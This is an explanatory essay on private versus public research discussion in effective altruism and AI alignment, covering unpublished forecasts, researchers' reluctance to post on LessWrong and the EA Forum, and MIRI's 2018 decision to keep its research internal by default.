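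A commenter agreed that such trust would be bad but wasn't sure it existed. The commenter had heard people say that something was maybe "in one of those secret google docs", but didn't think those people really trusted the process. A remark like that could equally be a joke or a complaint.

A second commenter had heard a fair number of remarks suggesting that people did trust reasoning they hadn't seen, although perhaps fewer as time went on. Most were about very large documents on AI safety and strategy that allegedly existed inside OpenAI and MIRI. The first commenter conceded that MIRI's unpublished reasoning persuaded people, but had seen nothing similar with OpenAI. Both accepted that some people deferred to unseen reasoning, but they disagreed about how far this extended beyond MIRI. They were relying on personal impressions, and may have known different people.

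The second commenter would also give a bit more weight to someone's view on the arrival of AGI if that person had thought about it enough to write a 200-page document. That seems reasonable so long as the extra weight stays small. For example, if you think a researcher is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that researchers write long documents in support of 60 percent of their correct views and 40 percent of their mistaken ones, learning that the document exists should raise your confidence in the view from 50 to 60 percent. Reading it could change your confidence much more, in either direction, because you might find an excellent argument or an obvious mistake.

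People can also count the same private draft more than once. If three acquaintances separately tell you that AGI will come soon, you may take them for three independent judgements, though they could all have read the same draft. If it isn't public, you will probably never find out. CarlaZoeC raised the related problem that readers with similar backgrounds may share the same blind spots. In a 2019 survey, 81 percent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, compared with 23 percent of philosophers in a separate survey. She accepted that the effective altruists could be right, but thought selection or groupthink might also explain the difference. The surveys didn't measure who reads private drafts, but they make it more plausible that eight readers from within the movement would overlook the same objection.

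The second commenter thought that authors could have good reasons not to publish, such as infohazards or better uses for their time, but that outside biology, many effective altruists worried far too much about infohazards. The commenter guessed that people kept too much private, partly because they were more concerned about their reputations than they needed to be, but said this was only a general expectation and could easily be wrong. Perhaps the biggest problem was that outsiders couldn't tell how good the process was. People without personal ties to those involved would give the documents less weight, and the commenter thought they would largely be right to. This would mainly hurt the movement's ability to convince sceptics.

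Some people reject the suspicion altogether. In another EA Forum discussion, someone mentioned rumours of secret documents and WhatsApp groups where leaders worked out how to hide their more controversial views. A commenter replied that every organisation has private documents and chats, and that banning them would make everyone less competent. This is a good defence of private discussions, but it doesn't help someone who is asked to accept a conclusion because of one.

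### Eight forecasts from 2017

A set of private forecasts became public in late 2025, and the episode shows how hard such material is to judge afterwards. On 20 December, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asked EA Forum readers to correct his account of what Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had believed about AI. People had often asked him in private for his criticisms of effective altruism. He had improvised answers rather than writing them up, and felt guilty because the people he was criticising had missed them and never had a chance to refute them.

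Yudkowsky believed that both groups had overestimated how long AGI would take and underestimated the risk of disaster, and that these beliefs had determined funding. His main example on timing was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which he said gave a median estimate of 30 years until AGI. He recalled staff telling him in person that the report represented the organisation's view and that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on views like it. He was inferring the funder's beliefs from a published report and remembered conversations, and he asked insiders for contrary evidence.

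The next day William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that in 2017 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had expected AGI in about 15 years. On 22 December Ord supplied the records of an exercise he had run in 2017 with many of FHI's well-known staff, though not Bostrom. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year, without seeing anyone else's. The eight curves reached 50 percent in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

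In order, the fourth and fifth of the eight forecasts are both 2034, so the overall median is 2034, which was then 17 years away. Ord was right to call this result robust, since removing any one forecast leaves it at 2034 and removing any two shifts it by at most half a year. The average is nearly 2041 because the two latest forecasts raise it. Ord's own median was 2034, so MacAskill's memory was off by only two years.

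Cotra's report gave considerably later dates than the FHI forecasters did. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about it on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the report gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2052 and almost an 80 percent chance by 2100. The FHI median of 2034 is 18 years earlier than the report's, or 16 years earlier using Yudkowsky's rounder figure of 30 years from 2020. The middle FHI forecaster gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2034, while a straight line between Cotra's first two figures gives transformative AI about a 16 percent chance by then.

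But the two forecasts were about different events. On 25 December Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean that the world economy would grow 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with 2 to 3 percent now, if people used the software wherever it was profitable. AGI could arrive years before it had such an effect. Barnett still expected transformative AI, on this definition, only around 2045. Different definitions could therefore explain some of the 16 to 18 years between the forecasts, but Ord's comment doesn't include the definition of AGI that his colleagues used.

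### What a late disclosure can prove

Ord thought the forecasts had held up well, and concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about the Oxford group. This is good evidence of what the group believed in 2017, because Ord was reading from curves that people had drawn at the time, and he reported all eight medians, including the ones that were awkward for his argument. The medians show that at least six of FHI's staff expected AGI much sooner than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

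The record is much weaker evidence that the group had unusual foresight, mainly because of how it became public. Ord released it in reply to a criticism that it helped answer. If the median had been 2075, he would have had little reason to mention it, and nobody else would have known to ask. Other groups may have made private forecasts that look foolish today, and we would be unlikely to hear about them.

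Suppose five groups each made a private forecast in 2017, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of looking accurate eight years later through luck alone. The chance that at least one would have an accurate-looking forecast to disclose is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. An outsider who sees only that forecast can't tell whether the group understood AI better than the others or got lucky. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people are more likely to mention an old forecast when it turned out to look right.

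It is also too early to know whether 2034 was right. Another commenter, titotal, told Yudkowsky that nobody could call these forecasts bad yet, because AGI had not arrived. They can't be called good yet either, for the same reason. In 2025 Ord could say only that 2034 still looked reasonable given recent progress, which compares the forecast with current opinion rather than with the outcome.

If FHI had published the curves in 2017, outsiders could have used them immediately, perhaps to decide whether to move into AI safety. An Open Philanthropy page last updated in July 2016 reported a survey of much-cited AI scientists, in which the median answer for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050. The page's author wanted to put similar questions to people who had thought about the subject for a long time, and named FHI and MIRI as places to find them. About a year later,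 FHI staff answered a question of this kind, and their median was 16 years earlier than the survey's.

Publication would also have exposed the forecasters to criticism. Cotra's estimate was public, so people have been able to argue with it for years and blame her for it. The FHI staff faced no comparable risk until one of them chose to reveal the numbers. Privacy allowed them to take credit if the forecast proved accurate and stay silent if it didn't. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, hadn't agreed with all of the public reports, but defended them as earnest attempts to show the reasoning so that others could engage with it.

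Yudkowsky's main question was whether people who expected AGI sooner had controlled substantial funding, or had received public backing from Open Philanthropy, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He had said in advance that private dissent wouldn't impress him. Forecast curves that stayed private until 2025 couldn't settle his question, even if they had been perfectly accurate.

MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter had the sense that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky had described. Another recalled a private 2018 talk hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers.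 The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous.

This infohazard argument is fairly plausible, since a widespread belief that AGI is near could attract investors as well as safety researchers. But if the recollection is right, an outsider who relied on published estimates would have thought the funder's circle expected AGI later than some of its advisers actually did. The person who described the talk still felt unable to say who had hosted it, so nobody else in the discussion could check the story.

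The LessWrong discussion also included a late publication with some evidence that the work began earlier. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's report on how quickly AI might advance with more computing power. Someone who had worked on the engineering said that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, responding to feedback and checking the results. Another commenter, who had observed the team, rejected the suspicion that the funder had waited until short timelines were respectable. The engineer's account makes Davidson's foresight more credible than his word alone would, but a dated public draft would have made the argument unnecessary.

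### Newcomers and insularity today

Like CarlaZoeC before it, the EA Forum essay *Doing EA Better* criticised effective altruism for intellectual insularity, opaque decisions and barriers to "deep" criticism. The fullest recent account of closed circles in alignment is a late 2025 article by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The article warns that funders belong to the same close circle as researchers, and that people in it may mistake groupthink for truth.

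Transformer's examples suggest that insiders also miss things. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, didn't engage with mainstream venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods. Some readers from that academic field could have pointed this out on early drafts, if invited. Transformer also quotes a paper warning that research on AI "scheming" comes mostly from a small set of overlapping authors in one tight-knit community, who might over-interpret signs of rogue behaviour. These examples don't show how common the problem is, and academic fields have closed circles too.

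A newcomer can still join the Alignment Forum by posting good work on LessWrong, though Transformer notes that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. This resembles Alice's interest in Bob's public remarks, except that the Forum's requirement is written down, so newcomers at least know what to aim for.

Training programmes offer a way into the field that depends less on already knowing someone. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) connects early-career researchers with mentors, who can presumably introduce them to others and show them drafts. But applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's, so most applicants will have to get noticed some other way.

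## Time, polish and fear of criticism: researchers explain why they do not post

Newcomers who post good work in the hope of being noticed need established researchers to read it and reply. At a research retreat in 2019, Wei Dai found that the vast majority of the many alignment researchers there never posted or commented on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or did so far less than he would have liked. He asked what could be done about this in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* (2019).

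### Dai's guesses

Dai hadn't had a chance to ask people at the retreat for their reasons, so he speculated from his own experience and what he called folk psychology. Eight of the ten possible reasons he listed were about how it feels to take part in public discussion. People might dislike harsh criticism, downvotes, getting fewer upvotes than they think they deserve, or getting little response at all. They might find public discussion adversarial, feel that they had lost a debate when the other person got more votes, or feel ignored when someone stopped replying. He later added that they might not want to leave a record of being wrong. The other two reasons were that writing comments takes more work than talking and that replies arrive slowly.

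Some of the people who answered mentioned votes and unpleasant criticism, but they said more about the time that writing takes, how finished a text has to be, and whether the readers are worth writing for. Dai's list didn't include that last reason.

The answers came from people willing to write at least one public comment about their reluctance. The silent researchers at the retreat may have been more afraid, or just less interested. Dai suggested that the LessWrong team run a survey to find out. He said that many people at the retreat knew about the two sites and read some of the posts, and he guessed that they also saw the sites as the main place to discuss alignment. Apart from private documents, the only alternative he knew of was a quiet mailing list run by FHI, mostly for its own researchers.

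### Five times faster in private

Rohin Shah agreed that writing comments took much more effort than talking. He gave the extreme example of a discussion with another researcher, TurnTrout, about impact measures, which score how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can penalise large side effects. The two had been exchanging long forum comments, then switched to private online messages. Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have on the forum.

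Another participant asked Shah whether the difference came from privacy, the chat format with its small text box, the absence of other people, or quick replies. Shah mainly credited the quick replies. He said privacy and the format had helped somewhat, and the absence of other people had not helped at all.

By privacy he meant that only TurnTrout had to understand his messages, not that he was protected from embarrassment. He could make claims without justifying them and explain only the ones they disagreed about, whereas readers expect a forum comment to have some depth and to justify its claims. If he made ten claims and TurnTrout accepted eight, he would have to defend two in a chat, but perhaps all ten on a forum, where he can't tell in advance which ones strangers will dispute.

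The fivefold figure is a rough estimate from a single conversation, and Shah couldn't have the same conversation both ways to compare. It is similar to Lukas_Gloor's estimate of the extra time polishing takes him, but Gloor saved time by not polishing, while Shah saved it mostly because he and TurnTrout could check after each short message that they still understood each other.

Shah admitted that the conversation was uniquely bad for introducing new people to the subject, and he wasn't sure he would understand it himself if he reread it two months later. He posted a distillation afterwards, but writing one takes time too. If a one-hour chat replaces five hours of comments, the researchers still save time as long as the distillation takes less than four hours, though they would save the full four hours by not writing one.

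Dai said people typically don't post their chat transcripts. Others then can't follow the reasoning, ask questions, or learn how to have such a discussion. They also can't spot a mistake both participants are making, which is a particular risk when two people are trying to agree quickly.

### Three costs that look alike

When researchers say they don't have time to post, they can mean that writing takes too many hours, that readers expect too much polish, or that a mistake would be too embarrassing. The answers in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* give all three reasons, sometimes within a few sentences of each other.

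One researcher said that writing comments takes time and that talking in person tends to add more value per minute. Short, unpolished comments would take less time, but the researcher worried about how they would look. They would contain frequent and sometimes consequential errors, which people excuse in a short conversation but not in writing. The researcher would also leave mistakes uncorrected and drop some discussions halfway. Readers might take such hasty comments as a sign that the person writing them isn't very good.

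Another researcher called posting "super-costly" because readers seemed to be used to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and "Scott" (presumably the blogger Scott Alexander) and to judge posts by that standard rather than as informal research conversation. In this researcher's view, even comments had to be very clear and easy to read. Someone else said that people on LessWrong expect posts to be referred to forever, and that it is hard to write something meant to last that long. Neither of them mentioned a fear of being wrong. Having to spend a week turning a research note into an essay could deter even a researcher who is quite relaxed about mistakes.

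An example with invented numbers shows how these deterrents interact. Suppose the researcher with the argument about safety tests thinks that posting it is worth 15 hours of her time. She can post a rough version after 4 hours, with a 30 percent chance that it contains an embarrassing error, or a polished version after 12 hours, with a 10 percent chance. Her total burden is the writing time plus the chance of an error multiplied by how much an error would hurt her, also measured in hours.

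| | Rough version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Total cost if an error costs her 20 hours | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Total cost if an error costs her 100 hours | 34 hours | 22 hours |

If an error would be as bad for her as losing 20 hours, she posts the rough version. If it would be as bad as losing 100, the polished version is better, but the work and the risk of error together still outweigh the 15 hours that posting is worth to her, so she posts nothing. She might explain that she doesn't have 12 hours to spare. That could be true, but she would have found 4 hours for the rough version if she had been less worried about errors. An assistant who saved her 3 hours wouldn't change her decision, but a pseudonym might, if it made an error much less harmful to her without making the post less valuable to her.

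A high standard can stop a researcher from posting even if she would face no consequences for errors. If readers ignore anything that looks like less than 16 hours' work, posting isn't worth it for her, and a pseudonym won't help. She needs readers who accept rough work, or someone else to polish it.

One participant suggested that researchers hire a secretary to take notes on their conversations. If something in the notes later looked wrong, the researchers could say that the secretary had probably made a mistake. The secretary would therefore protect them from criticism as well as save them time.

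Criticism can also take up an author's time without embarrassing her. Several participants said, as Raemon had in the Google Docs thread, that because onlookers are watching, authors have to answer even critics who miss the point. One compared it to discussing how a particular shade of green affects an object and being told that green doesn't exist and blue is the only real colour. Another worried that if he replied to objections to claims he hadn't made, people might think he had tacitly made them.

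### Writing for people with other assumptions

Shah's first reason was that he thought most readers of the two sites shared a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't hold. He first called this the MIRI viewpoint, while warning that the description was bad, and then switched to "viewpoint X" to make clear that he hadn't defined it precisely. He associated it with a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants. People who held it tended to want every idea to connect through logical steps to a full solution, and to prefer precision to robustness against errors. He also associated it with a security mindset, roughly the habit of looking for ways that a system could fail or an attacker could break it.

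Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on precision and utility functions, and thought the other features were reasonable in moderation. He was mainly put off by how few people there had views close to his own. He thought it fairly likely that a critical comment from someone with viewpoint X wouldn't be useful to him, but he would still feel obliged to answer it. Dai advised him not to feel obliged, and Shah replied that this was hard in practice.

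When Dai asked for evidence, Shah pointed to his own series of posts on value learning, or how AI systems could learn what people want. He wanted to get across the view in the third chapter, and had written the first two partly to help readers with viewpoint X understand why someone might hold it. The third chapter got fewer upvotes. This might reflect disagreement, but later parts of a long series often lose readers anyway. Shah also said that about the last 20 posts on the Alignment Forum all came from viewpoint X, leaving out the newsletters and a retrospective. That is more striking, although he sorted the posts himself, using a category he hadn't defined.

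The researcher who found posting such a burden had gone through the list of Alignment Forum members and thought it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented the field as a whole. This was also one person's impression, but it was based on the forum's membership rather than its posts.

A later discussion about joining the Forum suggests how such a skew could arise unintentionally. An administrator said that the team almost never invited people without a long record of alignment work it thought was good. An applicant who had published safety research said that getting a paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum. The administrator replied that the applicant didn't currently meet the bar, but that the team might have a blind spot about transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable. Researchers can publish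 such work in existing computer science journals more easily than some of the theoretical work, so the administrators didn't see much of it and couldn't easily recognise a good record in that field.

If people with other views leave, the audience becomes more uniform, which gives the next person with a different view less reason to stay. Shah still discussed his ideas with people who shared or understood his viewpoint, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Dai wished they would have these discussions online so he could listen, and thought this would also help students and independent researchers. He encouraged Shah to keep posting even if nobody engaged usefully, and Shah said he planned to.

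In *All of Jan Kulveit's Comments + Replies*, Kulveit similarly referred someone to three research initiatives and said little of this work would appear on LessWrong, because the site was "an unfavorable environment for this line of thinking". A reader who knew only LessWrong might therefore think few people were working on the subject.

Audience mismatch fits none of the six explanations exactly, though it is closest to a preference for private feedback. Writing faster or using a pseudonym won't help much if an author expects the wrong readers. He might happily post on a different public site, unlike someone who wants privacy itself.

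A researcher's reasons can also differ by subject. Kulveit thought public work on AI strategy probably did more harm than good, because good ideas would run into infohazards and bad ones would create confusion. Someone objected that *The Unilateralist's Curse* was public strategy research and had been valuable. Kulveit answered that a private process can still produce good public results. His view is what the infohazard explanation predicts for sensitive subjects, but the people who answered Dai were discussing participation in general and hardly mentioned infohazards.

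### What karma does to authors

The researcher who distrusted karma worried mainly that votes would influence their intuitive motivations and sense of which research was worth doing, pulling both towards the average taste on LessWrong, which they didn't think was that great. They also thought the field would gain more from people who worked out their own view of alignment than from people guided by what was popular on the site.

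A forum user who had hidden the karma on all comments, not just their own, found the scores hard to ignore. The user could already predict fairly well what the crowd would like, so the votes added little information, but seeing them still interfered with the user's motivation. Another person held back from posting because they would obsessively check for responses.

Members of the Alignment Forum have a badge, and the researcher thought people would find it hard not to treat them as officially approved experts. This could subtly affect what people thought and wrote, though it was not one of the researcher's main reasons for staying away. The researcher was also wary of cash prizes for answering questions, which might erode the cooperative spirit in which people had been sharing ideas. In the researcher's view, the LessWrong team paid attention to the obvious benefits of such tools and missed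 their effects on people's emotions.

In the LessWrong discussion *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a defender of weighted karma, like Habryka, wanted proven members to have more say. He thought the system had helped attract many good authors with very little internal politics. He acknowledged that it was a strong bet that the site's existing culture was healthy, and that people chase short-term rewards such as karma and comments. The team had set up an annual review of older posts partly to give authors a longer-term incentive.

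The review does more to address the worry that early votes reward the wrong things than the worry about taste. If its voters have the same taste as the people who voted when the post came out, an author with different interests gets the same signal later. But researchers who avoid the forum are still influenced by incentives. In a discussion of whether posting distorts people's thinking, someone pointed out that incentives elsewhere already influence us, and that a forum's could be better. For example, a researcher who only talks to colleagues may start to prefer the ideas that impress them.

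### The filtering problem

Criticism and downvotes keep some bad posts off a forum, but they bother some people more than others. Dai worried that a forum unpleasant enough to deter insensitive people from posting weak material would also deter some sensitive people who would have posted something good.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people each have one draft. Half the drafts are good and half are weak. In each group, 25 authors are thick-skinned and will tolerate 10 units of unpleasantness, while 25 are sensitive and will tolerate only 4. A weak post attracts twice as much unpleasantness as a good one.

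On a fairly gentle forum, a good post attracts 3 units of unpleasantness and a weak one 6. Sensitive authors with weak drafts stay away and everyone else posts, so readers get 50 good posts and 25 weak ones. Getting rid of those 25 weak posts requires raising the unpleasantness of a weak post above 10. A good post then attracts more than 5 units, which is too much for sensitive authors with good drafts, so readers get only 25 good posts and no weak ones.

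Dai's claim that some good material is necessarily lost in this way is slightly too strong. In the example, thick-skinned authors can tolerate 2.5 times as much criticism as sensitive ones. If critics treated weak posts three times as harshly as good ones, a forum could give good posts 3.5 units of criticism and weak posts 10.5, and lose only the weak ones. The loss depends on how well critics distinguish good work from bad, compared with how much authors differ in sensitivity. Complaints about irrelevant criticism therefore matter even when the criticism is polite, because such criticism discourages good authors without identifying weak work.

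A commenter on an earlier EA Forum post about reluctance to write generally wrote well and rarely felt like an impostor, but still found the forum intimidating. They thought this was good, because otherwise they would flood the site with random ramblings. They also suspected that many others had equally good or better ideas but set their bar for posting far too high. Telling everyone to stop worrying and post would have the wrong effect on people like the commenter, who suggested asking friends for personal advice instead.

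Dai proposed turning off downvotes on the Alignment Forum and being less critical of new users. In the example, both measures would bring back sensitive authors but also let in more weak posts. He also had ideas that avoid this trade-off, such as showing authors how many times people had read a post, or letting them respond to a comment with a couple of clicks so that nobody felt ignored. Shah's problem with feeling obliged to reply would also be smaller if a couple of clicks counted as a reply.

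### What writing catches

In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, someone who mostly thought about alignment on their own defended writing because it gives an author a long time to make sure that an idea isn't stupid. In conversation, they argued, it is easy for people to convince others and themselves even when they are confused. They still accepted nearly all the objections to writing, including that talking is easier, more immediately rewarding, and lets people guess, speak loosely and think together.

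On this view, some of the extra hours are part of the research. A gap like the one a reader found in the safety-test draft is easier to notice in writing than in conversation over lunch, where a colleague who already knows roughly what the author means may fill it in himself.

An attendee of a MIRI workshop on decision theory had promised to write up an idea from it about a "Pi-maximising agent". They could explain the idea fairly easily at a party, but got completely lost when they tried to write it down. They thought a lot of what MIRI knew was folklore of this kind. Perhaps the party version left out something they had never understood. The idea might also depend on so much background that even someone who understood it would struggle to write a short version. In either case, someone who heard it at the party wouldn't have discovered the difficulty.

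Another participant in Dai's thread said that online discussion makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, because in person someone can keep changing the subject and never commit to a position. Shah's experience seems to be the opposite, but he and TurnTrout were trying to understand each other and also had their messages in writing.

Some people find writing easier than talking, including one who said that talking about a technical subject took more of their time and energy. This person suspected that the forums mostly attract people who like to write out their thoughts carefully and alone, and that the missing researchers are the ones who don't. If so, regular forum users are poor judges of how much effort posting takes other people.

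### The EA Forum's answers in 2024

Five years later, on 4 March 2024, Stan Pinsent (2024) posted a similar question, *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?*, and invited people to answer publicly or through an anonymous form. The form received 20 responses in four days. The respondents chose to take part, and most were probably not alignment researchers, since the forum covers everything from global health to animal welfare. Their answers mainly help show whether the reasons in Dai's thread were specific to alignment.

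*This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (Pinsent, 2024) treats "too time-consuming" and "lack of time" as separate reasons for not posting. Pinsent took the first answer to imply that the bar for posting was very high, and the second to mean only that the person had a busy life. However, people filling in a short form may not have chosen their words with this distinction in mind.

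JJ Hepburn, who answered publicly, had several unpublished drafts that were short and covered only his main point. He felt that to publish them he would need to increase the time, effort and length tenfold, to deal with every obvious exception and rebuttal. He also found it stressful every time he posted or even commented, including in that thread, and he felt each downvote far more than an upvote. His tenfold estimate is even larger than Shah's, but most of the extra work seems to be for protecting himself from objections.

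MathiasKB thought that beginners don't post because they fear ridicule, while senior people don't have time to write to the forum's standard and would risk their reputations by posting anything worse. He thought that many good discussions were taking place in Signal chat groups, Google Docs and email threads instead. If experts moved these discussions to the forum, he expected too many people to join in with long, eloquent and wrong arguments, which the experts would have to spend time refuting to avoid looking as if they were dodging a hard question. He added that some people read the forum looking for material for hostile articles, and that if the leader of an organisation worded a comment poorly, these people would use it against them.

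A friendlier audience or a pseudonym might help a beginner. Jason, another forum user, thought pseudonyms should deal with most of the risk to people's reputations, although authors would also lose the credit for good posts. That is a bigger problem for a senior researcher, whose name may be why people pay attention. A pseudonym also doesn't give her more time to answer wrong arguments.

Some respondents doubted that lowering the barriers was a good idea. Jonny Spicer argued that a high bar keeps the discussion useful, citing the Alignment Forum, where the bar is even higher, though he wondered whether this made a community more vulnerable to groupthink. Toby Tremlett, who had joined the EA Forum's staff four months earlier, had expected users to criticize ideas harshly, but found that they generally downvoted unsuitable posts quietly and often gave helpful comments. Jason wasn't sure that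 quiet downvotes were better, since authors often don't know what they did wrong. Early downvotes also make others less likely to see the post, so a few voters can prevent a discussion.

Will Howard, a developer on the forum, thought the question put too little emphasis on the benefits of posting. People post when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he suggested that increasing the benefits could work at least as well as reducing criticism. Authors may get serious attention from people they respect, influence how a community spends its money, or find a job. He also noted that the posts with the most engagement tended to be about "drama", where personal criticism is more common. This is only weak evidence against fear as a general explanation, because the people who join those arguments may be the least sensitive to criticism.

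His point helps to explain why established researchers don't post. They already have jobs and colleagues who take them seriously, so they gain less from a post than a newcomer would. In Dai's thread, one person's only hypothesis was that researchers expected no benefit. An academic on the EA Forum similarly complained that a 9,000-word forum post counted for nothing on a CV, while the same text in a peer-reviewed journal would count for a lot. When someone in that position says "I'm too busy", they can mean that other writing would do more for their career.

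Larger surveys of forum users don't necessarily answer Dai's question. Sarah Cheng (2024), in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*, reported 609 valid responses on how people used the EA Forum and how it affected them. To answer Dai's question, a survey would have to reach the researchers who attend retreats and rarely use the forums, and ask them separately about time, standards, reputation and audience.

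Some authors post rough drafts because they doubt that arguments need to be polished first. In *DanielFilan’s Shortform Feed*, Daniel Filan posted a draft argument for making AI developers liable for catastrophic risks. He thought that people were usually supposed to flesh out posts, but wasn't sure that doing so would add much information here. A rough draft was enough for his purpose, since he hoped that readers would either support the policy or tell him about a problem he had missed.

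Others don't want feedback yet. *When you should not write on the EA Forum* (meugen, 2025) argued that criticism can harm an idea if it comes too early. It recommended developing an idea alone, then discussing it in a small community, and only then trying to popularise it. The EA Forum belongs to the middle stage, so someone who posts every thought there may skip the independent thinking that should come first. A person who holds this view would still wait to post even if editing were faster and readers were kinder.

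## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep research internal by default

The researchers in the forum threads were explaining personal habits. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted a policy of keeping its research internal by default. It published its reasons, only some of which concerned the dangers of sharing the research.

### What MIRI was trying to find

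Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think that assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024).

By 2018 MIRI described its aim as "deconfusion". Nate Soares, then its executive director, defined this as reaching the point where people can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. If 8 plus infinity equals infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. Such puzzles confused the best mathematicians of 1700, but an ordinary student today can avoid them by learning concepts developed since.

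Soares thought that alignment researchers were still confused about what it means for a system to reason about the real world. A Go program seems safe partly because it reasons only about a Go board, and some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who thought the forest was full of spirits was doing so, however mistakenly, and a chess program isn't. Until someone can explain the difference, nobody can state that part of the alignment problem precisely.

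In 2017 MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It wanted a method that would produce systems people could understand and direct from the start. Soares described the general themes of this work and mentioned that staff wrote much of the code in Haskell, but he gave no technical details.

### The rule

MIRI announced the policy on 22 November 2018 in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Staff would usually base that decision on a specific safety benefit they expected from release. They no longer needed a reason to withhold a result, so an idea that nobody assessed would stay private.

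In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said MIRI's decision seemed useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences. Soares said he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should lead any rational person to do the same.

### Reasons unrelated to danger

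The first reason for the decision was that MIRI wanted to move quickly. Soares thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and many of his colleagues were somewhat alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing. He also suspected that people have to resolve some confusions before others, and that small groups usually do this work. He concluded that MIRI should concentrate on research and leave influencing the wider field to others.

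Another reason was the time it takes to explain research to others. MIRI's researchers could make progress faster if they didn't have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which is roughly how an AI system could trust successors that reason as it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't putting much time into papers. MIRI still called the paper forthcoming in its review of 2018. MIRI was willing to publish this result, so secrecy can't explain the delay.

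Soares also doubted that half-formed ideas were much use to outsiders. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his understanding of electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed it in a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those and skip the notebooks. Soares often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI wrote them, so he thought outsiders weren't missing much without the unfinished work.

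These are good reasons not to write papers, but they don't justify a rule against release, since a researcher can put rough notes online in a few minutes. The Faraday comparison also partly supports openness, because Maxwell needed access to Faraday's work to find his equations.

### Two kinds of insight

Soares's fourth reason was capabilities spillover. He claimed only that MIRI's results might be dangerous, and he used two analogies to explain why it was hard to know.

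The harmless kind of insight resembles interval arithmetic. Computers usually give the result of a calculation as a single rounded number, but in interval arithmetic they give a lower and an upper bound. If an input is between 1.9 and 2.1, for example, its square root is between 1.378 and 1.450. This doesn't make a computer faster, but it tells the user how large the error could be. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

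The other kind resembles probability theory. Researchers relied on probability and statistics to develop machine learning, and still use them to think about their algorithms, even though probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself and a programmer can build a system that does without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to direct powerful AI might similarly give other people ideas for building it, in which case publishing the theory might do more harm than good.

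Soares thought it was very difficult to predict which ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later. He therefore favoured delaying sharing it, potentially for a very long time, while MIRI worked out where it led.

An example with invented numbers shows when delay makes sense. Suppose an insight would do 10 units of good if MIRI published it now, but only 6 in three years, because others would have less time to build on it. If it is like probability theory, publishing it would also do 40 units of harm. Let p be the chance of this, and suppose that MIRI can find out within three years. The expected values are:

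Publish now: 10 − 40p

Wait, and publish only if harmless: 6(1 − p)

Waiting is better if p is more than about 12 percent, but only if MIRI learns something in the meantime. Otherwise, it faces the same decision after three years with less to gain from publishing. Soares acknowledged that delay gives others less time to use a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

He also noted that spillover matters less if AGI is near, since MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was coming soon.

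### Thinking behind closed doors

The fifth reason was that researchers might think more freely if they knew nothing would be shared. Soares said that he and many others at MIRI flinched away from ideas when they hadn't considered whether those ideas might help capabilities. Checking took effort, and they had felt they needed to do it before telling even their colleagues. Under the new policy, they could develop an idea together and wait to assess its danger until they wanted to release it more widely.

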